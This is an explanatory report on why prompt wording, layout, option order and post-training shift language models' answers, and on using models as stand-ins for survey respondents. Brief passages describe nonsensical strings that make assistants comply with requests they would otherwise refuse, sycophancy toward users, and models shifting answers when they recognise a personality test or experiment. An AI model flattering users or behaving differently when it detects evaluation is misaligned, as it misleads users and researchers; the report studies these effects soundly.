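# Why prompt language, framing and fine-tuning change language models' answers, and what this means for using models as stand-ins for people

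## How a language model answers a question, and how it stands in for people

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. For some years researchers have also given these models survey questions and experiments, and used their answers in place of people's. Companies now sell this as a service. A model used this way is called a proxy. But the same model often answers differently when the question is translated, reworded or put in a different setting, and further training also changes its answers. People's answers shift with language, wording and setting too, though not always in the same cases or by the same amount.

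### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes its answer one word piece at a time. A piece can be a short word, part of a longer one or a digit. The model takes all the text so far, starting with the user's prompt, and calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. The software draws one piece from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the prompt asks for a number from 1 to 5, a single draw more or less determines the answer. The calculation uses the whole prompt as one string of text, including the question, the order of the options, the language, the line breaks and any description of the person answering.

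A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. The model first gives each candidate piece i a raw score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives 60% to the answer "4", 30% to "3" and 10% to "5". At T = 0.5 the figures become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the software always picks "4". Temperature therefore widens or narrows the answers but never changes their ranking, so a researcher cannot use it to repair a proxy that leans the wrong way.

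The scores come from training. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) describes the usual process. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in its training text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example replies, ask people to rate its outputs, train a separate "reward model" to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its replies score well. Anyone with access to the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. This report uses the term "fine-tuning on human answers" when those texts are recorded answers from surveys or experiments.

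A base model's probabilities estimate what a writer would put next. After post-training, they also reflect which replies raters preferred from an assistant, and nobody asked those raters to pick the reply a typical survey respondent would give.

### *Homo silicus*

Horton's paper also gave the practice its best-known name, *Homo silicus*. The first draft, from 2023, used versions of GPT-3, and a revision from February 2026 repeats and extends the work on later models. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational person, by specifying a budget and some preferences and deducing how that person would behave. Horton and colleagues propose using *Homo silicus* for the same job. The researcher describes a person and a situation in a prompt and runs the model to see what choice it produces. They expect this to work because the training text contains many examples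 of people haggling, weighing job offers and complaining about prices, as well as most published social science.

Their simplest experiment is based on a 1986 survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, which asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4, a 2023 model, at temperature 1. They tried four new prices between $16 and $100 and added a persona prompt (a description of the person who is supposed to be answering) with one of six political positions, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". They ran each of the 24 combinations 100 times, which gave 2,400 answers. Left-leaning personas judged the increases more harshly than right-leaning ones, and bigger increases generally drew worse ratings. In about half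 of the combinations, though, all 100 answers were identical.

That is in tension with the paper's argument elsewhere that a language model is more like a random number generator than an estimator of averages. On this argument, a model trained on millions of reports of random numbers between 0 and 1 will return any number in that range, not 0.5 every time. If this held for opinions, a model's draws would reproduce the variety of people's views without further help. There is no human benchmark for the separate combinations, because the 1986 survey recorded little about its respondents' politics, but a hundred real people who share a political label would seldom all agree.

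A model with no persona is not a safe stand-in for the average person either. Horton and colleagues ran a set of games in which one player chooses how to split money with another, for example 600 for herself and 400 for the other player, or 300 and 700. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek all chose quite differently from the original human subjects, although the published results were almost certainly in their training data. The researchers then built three personas, one that cared only about the total payoff, one only about fairness and one only about itself, and looked for the mixture that best fitted the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 37% total payoff, 10% fairness and 53% self-interest. They then applied the mixtures to a different set of two-stage games. This roughly halved the mean squared error across the four models, from 0.182 without personas to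 0.094, but finding the mixtures required human data.

Horton and colleagues do not present simulated answers as findings about people, and they write that the results still need confirmation with human subjects. They recommend the method mainly for pilots: trying out a design cheaply, checking whether the wording of a question matters, working out how many subjects the real experiment needs. I

would be wrong to treat the wording check as the modest item on that list, because it is worth something only if the model reacts to wording as people do.

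### Polls, customers and copies of individuals

Polling is where this idea has been applied most literally, partly because real respondents have become hard to reach. *Using AI for Political Polling*, by Berger, Schneier and colleagues, cites figures from the US Pew Research Center showing that the share of people it telephoned who agreed to talk fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% by 2018. The polling newsletter Silver Bulletin describes the basic method of simulating respondents with a model. A pollster gives the model a demographic profile, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, asks it the survey question, and repeats this a few thousand times with other profiles. Each answer counts as one simulated respondent, and together they form a silicon sample. Argyle and colleagues simulated American voters in a similar way in *Out of One, Many* (2023).

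The best-known seller of such samples is Aaru, a New York company founded in March 2024. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aaru assembles thousands of simulated people, each with an age, income, zip code and gender, and that its clients include EY, McDonald's and Bayer. Before the 2024 US election, Semafor's *No people, no problem* reported that a typical Aaru poll had around 5,000 simulated respondents, took at most 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of humans. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited an Aaru figure for the share of people who trust their doctors and nurses, but did not at first disclose that it came from a simulation (New Statesman, 2026).

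A larger silicon sample measures the model's own distribution of answers more precisely but gets no closer to the public's, because each simulated respondent is another draw from the same model. In a poll, each extra person adds some new information about the public. Silver Bulletin therefore calls a "margin of error" meaningless for silicon samples and treats them as predictions of what a poll would find.

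Market researchers want simulated customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* that Simile, a startup in Palo Alto, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. The previous autumn, the pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85–99%.

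Researchers use the word "twin" in more than one sense. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, distinguish segment personas from digital twins in the narrow sense. A segment persona is built from a few demographic facts and represents a segment of the population. A digital twin draws on one real person's data, such as hundreds of earlier survey answers or the transcript of a two-hour interview, and should answer new questions as that person would. Researchers can combine twins into any group, but they cannot break a segment persona down into individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists further advantages: a model does not tire, researchers can survey it repeatedly, and they can put it through scenarios that would harm a human subject.

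### Measures of agreement

Before measuring how well a model stands in for people, researchers have to decide whether it should predict what people do or what they say in a survey. EY surveyed 3,600 people in 30 countries about wealth, and 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's president, Ned Koh, told Roytburg that the real figure is 20% to 30%, and that Aaru's simulated respondents gave roughly 40%. By those figures, the simulation predicted behaviour better than the survey did, but it missed the survey result by about 42 points. Silver Bulletin advises caution about the comparisons Aaru and EY have published, since nobody registered a prediction in advance. Most research on proxies uses the narrower target of matching the answers people would give if asked.

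Studies usually report the mean as their main result. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the two spreads are equal, and 0 means every simulated respondent gave the same answer. Low ratios are common. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a test by Peng and colleagues in which digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

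Other measures compare the whole pattern of answers. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, let P be people's distribution, Q the model's, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It ignores the order of the scale, so if every person answers 5, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers 1 both score 1. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order. It is the smallest average number of scale points the model's answers would have to move to match the distribution of people's answers, which is 1 for the model that always answers 4 and 4 for the model that always answers 1. On a five-point scale, one can compute it by finding the share of people's answers and the share of the model's answers at or below each point from 1 to 4, then adding up the four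 absolute differences between them.

A model's answers can have the same mean as people's and still be distributed very differently. Suppose half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, while the model always answers 3. Both means are 3, so a client who saw only the mean would think a divided public was moderate. People's standard deviation is 2 and the model's is 0, so the spread ratio is 0. The Wasserstein distance is 2, because each of the model's answers would have to move two points to match the people's.

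Even a perfect match on the whole distribution can hide an error. Suppose that everyone who answers 1 is over 50 and everyone who answers 5 is younger, and that a second model has the two groups the wrong way round:

| | Mean | Spread ratio | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance | Younger minus older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | – | – | – | +4 |
| Model that always answers 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
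| Model with the groups reversed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Models used as stand-ins for people get group differences wrong in both directions. According to Silver Bulletin's reading of the academic research, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans, for instance, is too small. For Pew, Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The studies differ in their set-ups, so both results may be right, but no single correction will work for every silicon sample.

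Digital twins can also be scored on how well each twin's answers match those of its own human. Kinzinger and Hartmann measure how close the two answers are on the response scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 gets 0.833. Such scores need a baseline for comparison, since random answers scored 0.629 in the test by Peng and colleagues.

### Staying still and moving

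All these measures apply to one version of one question, but a proxy also has to respond to changes in the question as people do. Some changes affect only irrelevant features, which are parts of the prompt that can vary without changing what is being asked, such as the order of the options, the layout or, if the translation is faithful, the language. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when only these features change. Framing is the role, setting, source or wording used to present a question whose content stays the same.

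Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people choose an option more often when it is presented as the status quo, so a model that ignored this label would be more consistent than people but a worse stand-in for them. Horton and colleagues gave five models one of the 1988 problems, dividing a safety budget between cars and highways, and presented each option in turn as the current policy. All five models tended to favour whichever option had that label. The label multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-4o. The paper compares only the direction of the effect with the human result, so it doesn't establish which of these figures is closer to the size of the effect in people.

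A good proxy for people changes its answers only when people change theirs, and by about the same amount. Testing this requires human answers to both versions of the question. Suppose a new wording raises people's average answer from 3.0 to 3.4. A model that stays at 3.0 fails, and so does one that jumps from 3.0 to 4.2. A model that goes from 2.5 to 2.9 gets the size of the change right but both averages wrong. That may be good enough for an experimenter measuring the effect of the wording, but it is no use to a pollster who wants the average.

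People's answers to the same question also change over time. Berger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 reproduced Americans' answers fairly well on abortion and the Supreme Court but failed on US intervention in Ukraine. Its simulated liberals mostly opposed intervention and its simulated conservatives supported it, the reverse of what people were saying after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the invasion. Later models have later data, and Aaru gives its simulated people news they would be likely to read. This helps with events the news has covered, but it doesn't show the model how a particular group has reacted to them. Nate Silver argues in Silver Bulletin that a shift of opinion within such a group will go unnoticed unless someone asks its members.

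## Explanations for why irrelevant features of a prompt change the answer

A language model's answers can change when a question is faithfully translated or its answer options are reordered, which would not happen if the model held one fixed opinion on every question. Researchers have proposed four explanations for these changes, and each calls for a different fix.

### The prompt as evidence about the speaker

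A model learns from text by many people who disagree with one another, and much of that text is unsigned. To predict the next word well, the model has to infer from the text so far what kind of person is probably writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single unnamed author, and trained a small language model on them. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% fitted an author from the first camp, 33% fitted the second camp, and 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set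 the starting state to the average for the first camp, the model produced that camp's statements 89% of the time.

This model has no overall view on the disputed statements. It reproduces several views, and the opening of a text selects among them. In symbols:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_z P(answer | z, prompt) × P(z | prompt)

Here z is a kind of speaker. The first factor is the probability that this speaker gives the answer, and the second is the weight the prompt gives that speaker. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, written as an integral, to describe base models.

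In an invented case with two speakers, speaker A says yes to a question 80% of the time and speaker B 30%. If the prompt gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model says yes with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. If the same question is put in words more typical of B, and the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%. It falls by 25 percentage points even though each speaker still says yes as often as before.

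Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a persona prompt with a handful of demographic facts fits a very large number of people, so Kang and colleagues point out that two runs of the same prompt may produce people whose other traits conflict. They don't regard this as an error by the model, since the researcher never specified which person was meant.

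Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested whether unrelated text shifts the mixture. They gave a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 standard questionnaires on personal and cultural values, each with 50 random orderings of the answer options. They placed a short chat about chess or grammar, or a Wikipedia paragraph about jazz or heavy metal, before the questions. In another version, they formatted the question as Python, C++ or LaTeX code. The topic of the chat and the layout each produced significant shifts in all ten personal values and all six cultural ones. For example, the model scored lower on benevolence with the C++ layout than in an ordinary chat. Kovač and colleagues use the term "perspectives" rather than "characters" because a log file or a program has no single author with a personality. They also count the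 language of the prompt among the things that induce a perspective.

If this explanation is right, a prompt that raises B's weight should move the answer towards B on every question where A and B disagree. A shift that matches no group of writers would be evidence against the explanation. The C++ result is hard to judge by this standard. People may express less benevolence in and around C++ code, but nobody predicted that beforehand, and Kovač and colleagues describe the shifts as hard to predict. Researchers can nearly always find a speaker who fits a result afterwards, so to really test the explanation they have to name the speaker in advance.

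Most models used as proxies have been post-trained, and researchers also dispute whether the mixture still describes models after post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that it does. In their account, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over characters, and post-training updates that distribution, with each training example as evidence about what the assistant character is like. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can still shift it. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. Lu and colleagues also found that some conversations, including emotional ones, could move a model away from the assistant end.

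Kang and colleagues argue the opposite, that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the prompt. They compared seven open models before and after post-training. The base versions predicted human replies about as well as their own output, while the assistant versions predicted human replies much less well. This is good evidence that post-training narrows the mixture, but it does not show that the prompt no longer affects it. The GPT-3.5 model whose values shifted with a C++ layout, for example, had been post-trained.

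Researchers have found nearly nonsensical strings that make assistants comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, and it is hard to imagine any character who would be persuaded by them. Marks and colleagues attribute this to faults in how the model simulates a character. That may be right, but no evidence could disprove an account that treats every exception as a fault, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is.

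### Preferences for labels, positions and common words

A model may also favour an answer because of the letter or word that stands for it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on tasks such as labelling film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" after a few worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. In a task with 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

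Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the lean and divides it out. The researcher keeps the prompt but replaces the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would now give each label 50%, and GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. For a real review, one divides the probability of each label i by the probability it received for "N/A":

q_i ∝ p_i / p_i(N/A)

Suppose a model gives a review 60% "Positive" and 40% "Negative", and its lean is 61.8% toward "Positive" and 38.2% toward "Negative". Dividing each probability by the matching lean gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative", by 52% to 48%. The lean changes with the examples, their order and the layout, so the researcher has to measure it again for each prompt. This correction, called calibration, raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

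Calibration is harder to justify for opinion surveys. Zhao and colleagues could aim for an even split because half the reviews in their test were positive, but nobody knows the right split for a survey question with the content removed. If people agree with most survey statements, a model's tendency to choose the word "agree" may partly reflect how people answer, and calibration would remove that part along with the bias.

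In a normal multiple-choice question, the letter A also marks the first option, so a model that prefers A may be responding to the letter or to the position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two in 20 models. They either shuffled the letters, so that B might stand beside any option, or removed them and had the model choose by the text of the option. They measured how much the rate of correct answers varied with the letter of the right option. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so its preference was mostly for letters. In other models, including Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, much of the bias remained without letters, so position played some part. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were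 in random order and that it should consider them without bias did not help (6.1 points).

Zheng and colleagues model the observed answer as a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × support(option text)

The prior is the model's preference for a letter regardless of the answer it labels, and the support depends only on the answer's content. If the prior causes a shift, the model should favor the same letters across topics, and averaging over rotated options should cancel the effect. A shift that remains after this averaging has some other cause. Zheng and colleagues also found that models of different sizes trained on the same text often preferred different letters. The preference therefore probably doesn't just reflect how often each letter is the right answer in the training text, and it probably has little to do with imagined speakers.

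Most of these studies measure only the probabilities for the first word piece of the reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares these with the answers that post-trained models write out, and argues that the written answers are more robust. Researchers may therefore find different amounts of bias in the same model depending on whether they measure probabilities or read the written answers.

### What the prompt leaves unsaid

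A short prompt about a purchase leaves out almost everything about the shop, the day and the customer's past, and the model's answer depends on how it fills in these details. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this undermines simulated experiments, because changing one stated fact also changes what the model fills in. Their paper, revised in November 2025, uses 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the normal price. They had GPT-4o-mini complete sentences about details the prompt left out. When they raised the current price, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer had paid last time and for the price of a competing product. Neither should depend on the current price in an experiment, because the researcher picks that price at random.

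They then asked whether the customer would buy. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, demand fell as the price rose. GPT-4o-mini's demand curve first rose and then fell, even without the unusual case of a zero price.

The argument is easiest to see in the same form as the mixture of speakers, with unstated circumstances u in place of z. A prompt that mentions only the price invites the first of these quantities, and the experimenter wants the second:

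P(buy | price) = Σ_u P(buy | price, u) × P(u | price)

P(buy | do(price)) = Σ_u P(buy | price, u) × P(u)

do(price) means that somebody sets the price rather than observing it. Suppose that at a price of $2, 60% of customers buy in a discount shop and 90% in an expensive one, and that at $4 the figures are 10% and 70%. If both kinds of shop are equally likely at either price, raising the price from $2 to $4 cuts purchases from 75% to 40%. But a price of $4 also suggests an expensive shop. If the probability of an expensive shop rises from 0.2 at $2 to 0.8 at $4, purchases fall only from 66% to 58%, and most of the effect of the price disappears.

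Stating more of the circumstances in the prompt helps only partly and can introduce new errors. Adding demographic details improved GPT's demand curves but did not fix them. When the prompt stated the competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competing product and refused it otherwise, though real shoppers are seldom so attentive. Gui and Toubia call this focalism, meaning that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they gradually increased the number of real people's traits used to describe simulated customers from 14 to 30, the error first fell and then rose again.

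Gui and Toubia prefer what they call unblinding. Researchers normally don't tell human subjects how an experiment is designed, and most simulations follow the same practice. Gui and Toubia instead tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced the error in every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still about 40 percentage points. After fine-tuning on the survey data, the error was 0.113 with unblinded prompts and 0.134 with blinded ones.

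The comparison has a weakness, because the prompts differ in more than the description of the experiment. The blinded prompt gives the model the role of a customer, while the unblinded one gives it the role of an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain may come from this change of role. Gui and Toubia also offer a proof that better models alone will not solve the problem, because no model can get both answers right if one prompt can stand for two questions with different right answers. This is true, but a model that always took the experimental reading would give experimenters the answers they need, so the practical effect of the ambiguity should be measured for each new model.

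If this explanation is right, the shift in a model's answers should shrink when the prompt includes the missing facts or a statement that they don't vary. If the answer changes with the wording even though the model fills in the same details, something else is causing the change.

### Post-training and the wish to please

Post-training rewards replies that raters like. This can concentrate probability on one standard reply and teach the model to say what the asker seems to want, and either effect could change its answers.

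*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains why models favour the standard reply by drawing on work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters favour the more typical of two equally correct responses. Even a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would therefore push towards conventional answers, and collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how far answers can narrow. On prompts where they should have picked each option equally often, post-trained models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the gap between the options' raw scores was over 14, which means odds of more than a million to one at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 to one at temperature 2.

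When a model's answers vary this little, many small changes to a prompt will not change them. But when a change makes another option the most likely, nearly all of the simulated respondents switch together, so a silicon sample can swing from almost unanimous agreement to almost unanimous disagreement.

Research on people also finds a wish to please. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* defines these effects as participants distorting their behaviour to confirm what they take to be the researcher's hypothesis. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in models by giving them a 100-item personality questionnaire and changing only how many questions went into each prompt. When the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the desirable end of all five traits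 by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations, becoming more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, for example. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to recognise a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions, even when the prompt contained only one question.

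A model that tended to agree with statements would produce some of this pattern. Salecha and colleagues therefore reversed the items, so that agreeing meant admitting to the undesirable trait. The shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations, so a tendency to agree explains at most part of it. They did not compare models before and after post-training. If base models shifted just as much, post-training could not be the cause.

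The tendency to please also affects some answers more than others. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulations fail specifically on people whose willingness to buy declines during the conversation. Correcting every answer by the same amount would therefore not fix the problem.

### Where the explanations compete

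Several of these causes can act on a single answer. In the invented case above, the wording typical of speaker B brought the share of yes answers down to 40%. Suppose the options also carry letters, and the model has a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If "yes" is option A, its weight is 0.4 × 0.6 and the weight of "no" is 0.6 × 0.4, so the share of yes answers is 50%. If "yes" is option B, the share is 31%. Averaging the two orders gives about 40% again, so rotating the options removes the effect of the letter preference but not the effect of the imagined speaker.

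In other cases, the explanations are rival accounts of the same result. Salecha's models may have learned in post-training to present themselves well. Or they may have learned from ordinary text that people describe themselves flatteringly in personality tests, in which case the prompt has only made them more likely to answer as such people do.

Similar doubts apply to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. Earlier studies cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that it varies with the user's language and with whether the prompt says "I believe" or "they believe". But a user who states an opinion also provides information, and *BASIL* (2025) points out that a changed answer may then be a reasonable update rather than flattery. One test avoids this problem by describing a quarrel once from each side and checking whether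 the model clears both parties of blame. The two verdicts can't both be right, so new information doesn't easily justify the change.

Researchers disagree about how much to tell the model. Gui and Toubia want the prompt to reveal the experiment. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, want to hide it, in case the model recognises the experiment and reproduces the known result. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the instructions from 34 published simulations of group behaviour. When asked, the models correctly identified the experiment in 47.6% of cases, but this doesn't show that they changed their answers to fit it. Zhou and colleagues also re-ran five experiments under their principles, and the published effects often vanished or reversed. However, the principles also cover memory, interaction and much else, so hiding the experiment may not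 explain the changes.

The two recommendations may suit different studies. Gui and Toubia's prompt reveals how the price was drawn but no hypothesis, and buying a packet of crisps has little moral significance. Revealing the design looks riskier when one answer is clearly nicer, as in a study of generosity. People's behaviour seems fairly robust to learning the hypothesis. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), researchers told some of the 2,254 participants the hypothesis, in tasks that included dividing money and judging a moral dilemma. This changed what participants believed the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour. If a model's answers do change when it is told the hypothesis, it is a worse proxy for those participants, even if the extra information would have improved its forecasts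 of their shopping.

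## Experiments that change the wording, format or order of a question

### Layout alone

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts to test whether it mattered. Until then, most researchers who tested language models had written one prompt per task and said little about its layout, assuming that it hardly mattered. Sclar and colleagues used prompts with fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and changed the punctuation after each field's name, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering style. They kept the instruction, the worked examples and the question the same.

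Researchers tested ten random prompt layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst layouts. Across several versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, the median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. GPT-3.5, which they tested on 320 layouts, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models and post-trained models had such gaps too, and a layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. When either the 13B or the 70B version of Llama 2 beat the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would reverse the result by at least two points.

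These experiments used old models and tasks with right answers. Survey questions have none, so researchers who applied the same design to surveys had to compare distributions of answers instead of accuracy.

### The order and labels of the options

In its yearly American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of people about their sex, health insurance, work and family. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 of its questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without giving them a persona. They measured the probability that each option's letter would come next, rather than letting the models write a reply, and compared these probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

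To measure how evenly the answers are spread over k options, they used normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k

The entropy H is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if all options are equally common. A yes-or-no question that 95% of people answer with "no" scores 0.29. The entropy of people's answers varied a great deal between questions. People split almost evenly on the question about sex and very unevenly on whether they had given birth in the past year. A base model's entropy, however, was much the same for every question and depended mainly on the model's size, which would be odd if the model were responding to the content of the questions.

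The models were mostly responding to the letters labelling the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. In their example, a model is asked whether someone has given birth in the past 12 months. When "Yes" is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, which makes 88% "yes" once the two are scaled to add up to 100%. When "No" is option A, the model gives A 0.80 and B 0.15, so "yes" falls to 16%. The average across the two orders is 52%. All 43 models were noticeably biased towards or away from A, and post-training did not reduce the bias.

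After averaging, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were not much closer to the public's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Averaging over both answer orders removes the order bias, but it can't produce an opinion that the model's answers didn't contain. A model that always picks A, whatever A stands for, will average exactly 50–50 on every yes-or-no question, just like a model with no leaning. Researchers should therefore also report how far the answers moved when the order changed.

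The same result undermines some claims about whom models represent. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) reported that base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the surveys used, these were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were closest to an even split, so a model that answered at random would also have matched them best.

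Takemoto asked several models which group a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, offering two outcomes called "Case 1" and "Case 2", and reported that most models shared some human preferences, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the results for Llama-2-7B but found that the program generating the dilemmas had not balanced the two cases. Case 1 favoured the larger group about three quarters of the time, and it favoured pets over humans and the old over the young about as often. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" would therefore appear to hold all three preferences. When Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama-2-7B's apparent preferences reversed.

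They then generated balanced dilemmas. One version of the OLMo model chose Case 2 in 99% of them. Larger models, such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4, did show consistent preferences on several dimensions, though often not the ones Takemoto had reported. (The number in these names is the count of parameters, the values that training adjusts, so 70B means 70 billion.) Single answers remained fragile, as this table of the share that changed shows:

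| Change to the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 20% |
| The two labels trade places | 65% | 37% |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes a question | 69% | 11% |

These percentages probably overstate the effect of the edits, because Oh and Demberg ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, at which some answers would change even if the prompt did not. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures this randomness separately, by running one unchanged prompt ten times, and measures the effect of wording by running 30 differently worded prompts at temperature zero.

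### Models compared with people

Pollsters have known for decades that people react to the form of a question. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, built their test on this. They took opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and rewrote them in five ways that earlier studies had found to shift people's answers:

- inviting agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that…");
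- asking about "forbidding" something instead of "not allowing" it;
- reversing the order of the options;
- adding a "don't know" option;
- adding or removing a middle option.

The researchers also made three changes that should not affect people's answers, each of which added typing errors or rearranged letters within words. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families answered each version 50 times.

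Tjuatja and colleagues found that no model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five changes. Llama-2-70B came closest, with four. Every model also reacted significantly to some of the typing errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the first option 5.5 percentage points more often when the question invited agreement, as people tend to, but 19 to 29 points less often when letters in the same questions were rearranged. The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less than the base models to the changes that affect people, and more to the typing errors. When both versions reacted significantly to an error, the chat version's shift was on average 68% larger.

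One of the human-like changes, between "forbid" and "not allow", was a poor test. Its score subtracts the "yes" answers to one version from the "no" answers to the other, and "yes" was always option A, so a model that always chose A would score −100. The base versions of Llama 2 scored between −42 and −60, which could reflect little more than the preference for A that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured. The question that invites agreement doesn't have this problem, because its score compares how often the model chose A between the two versions.

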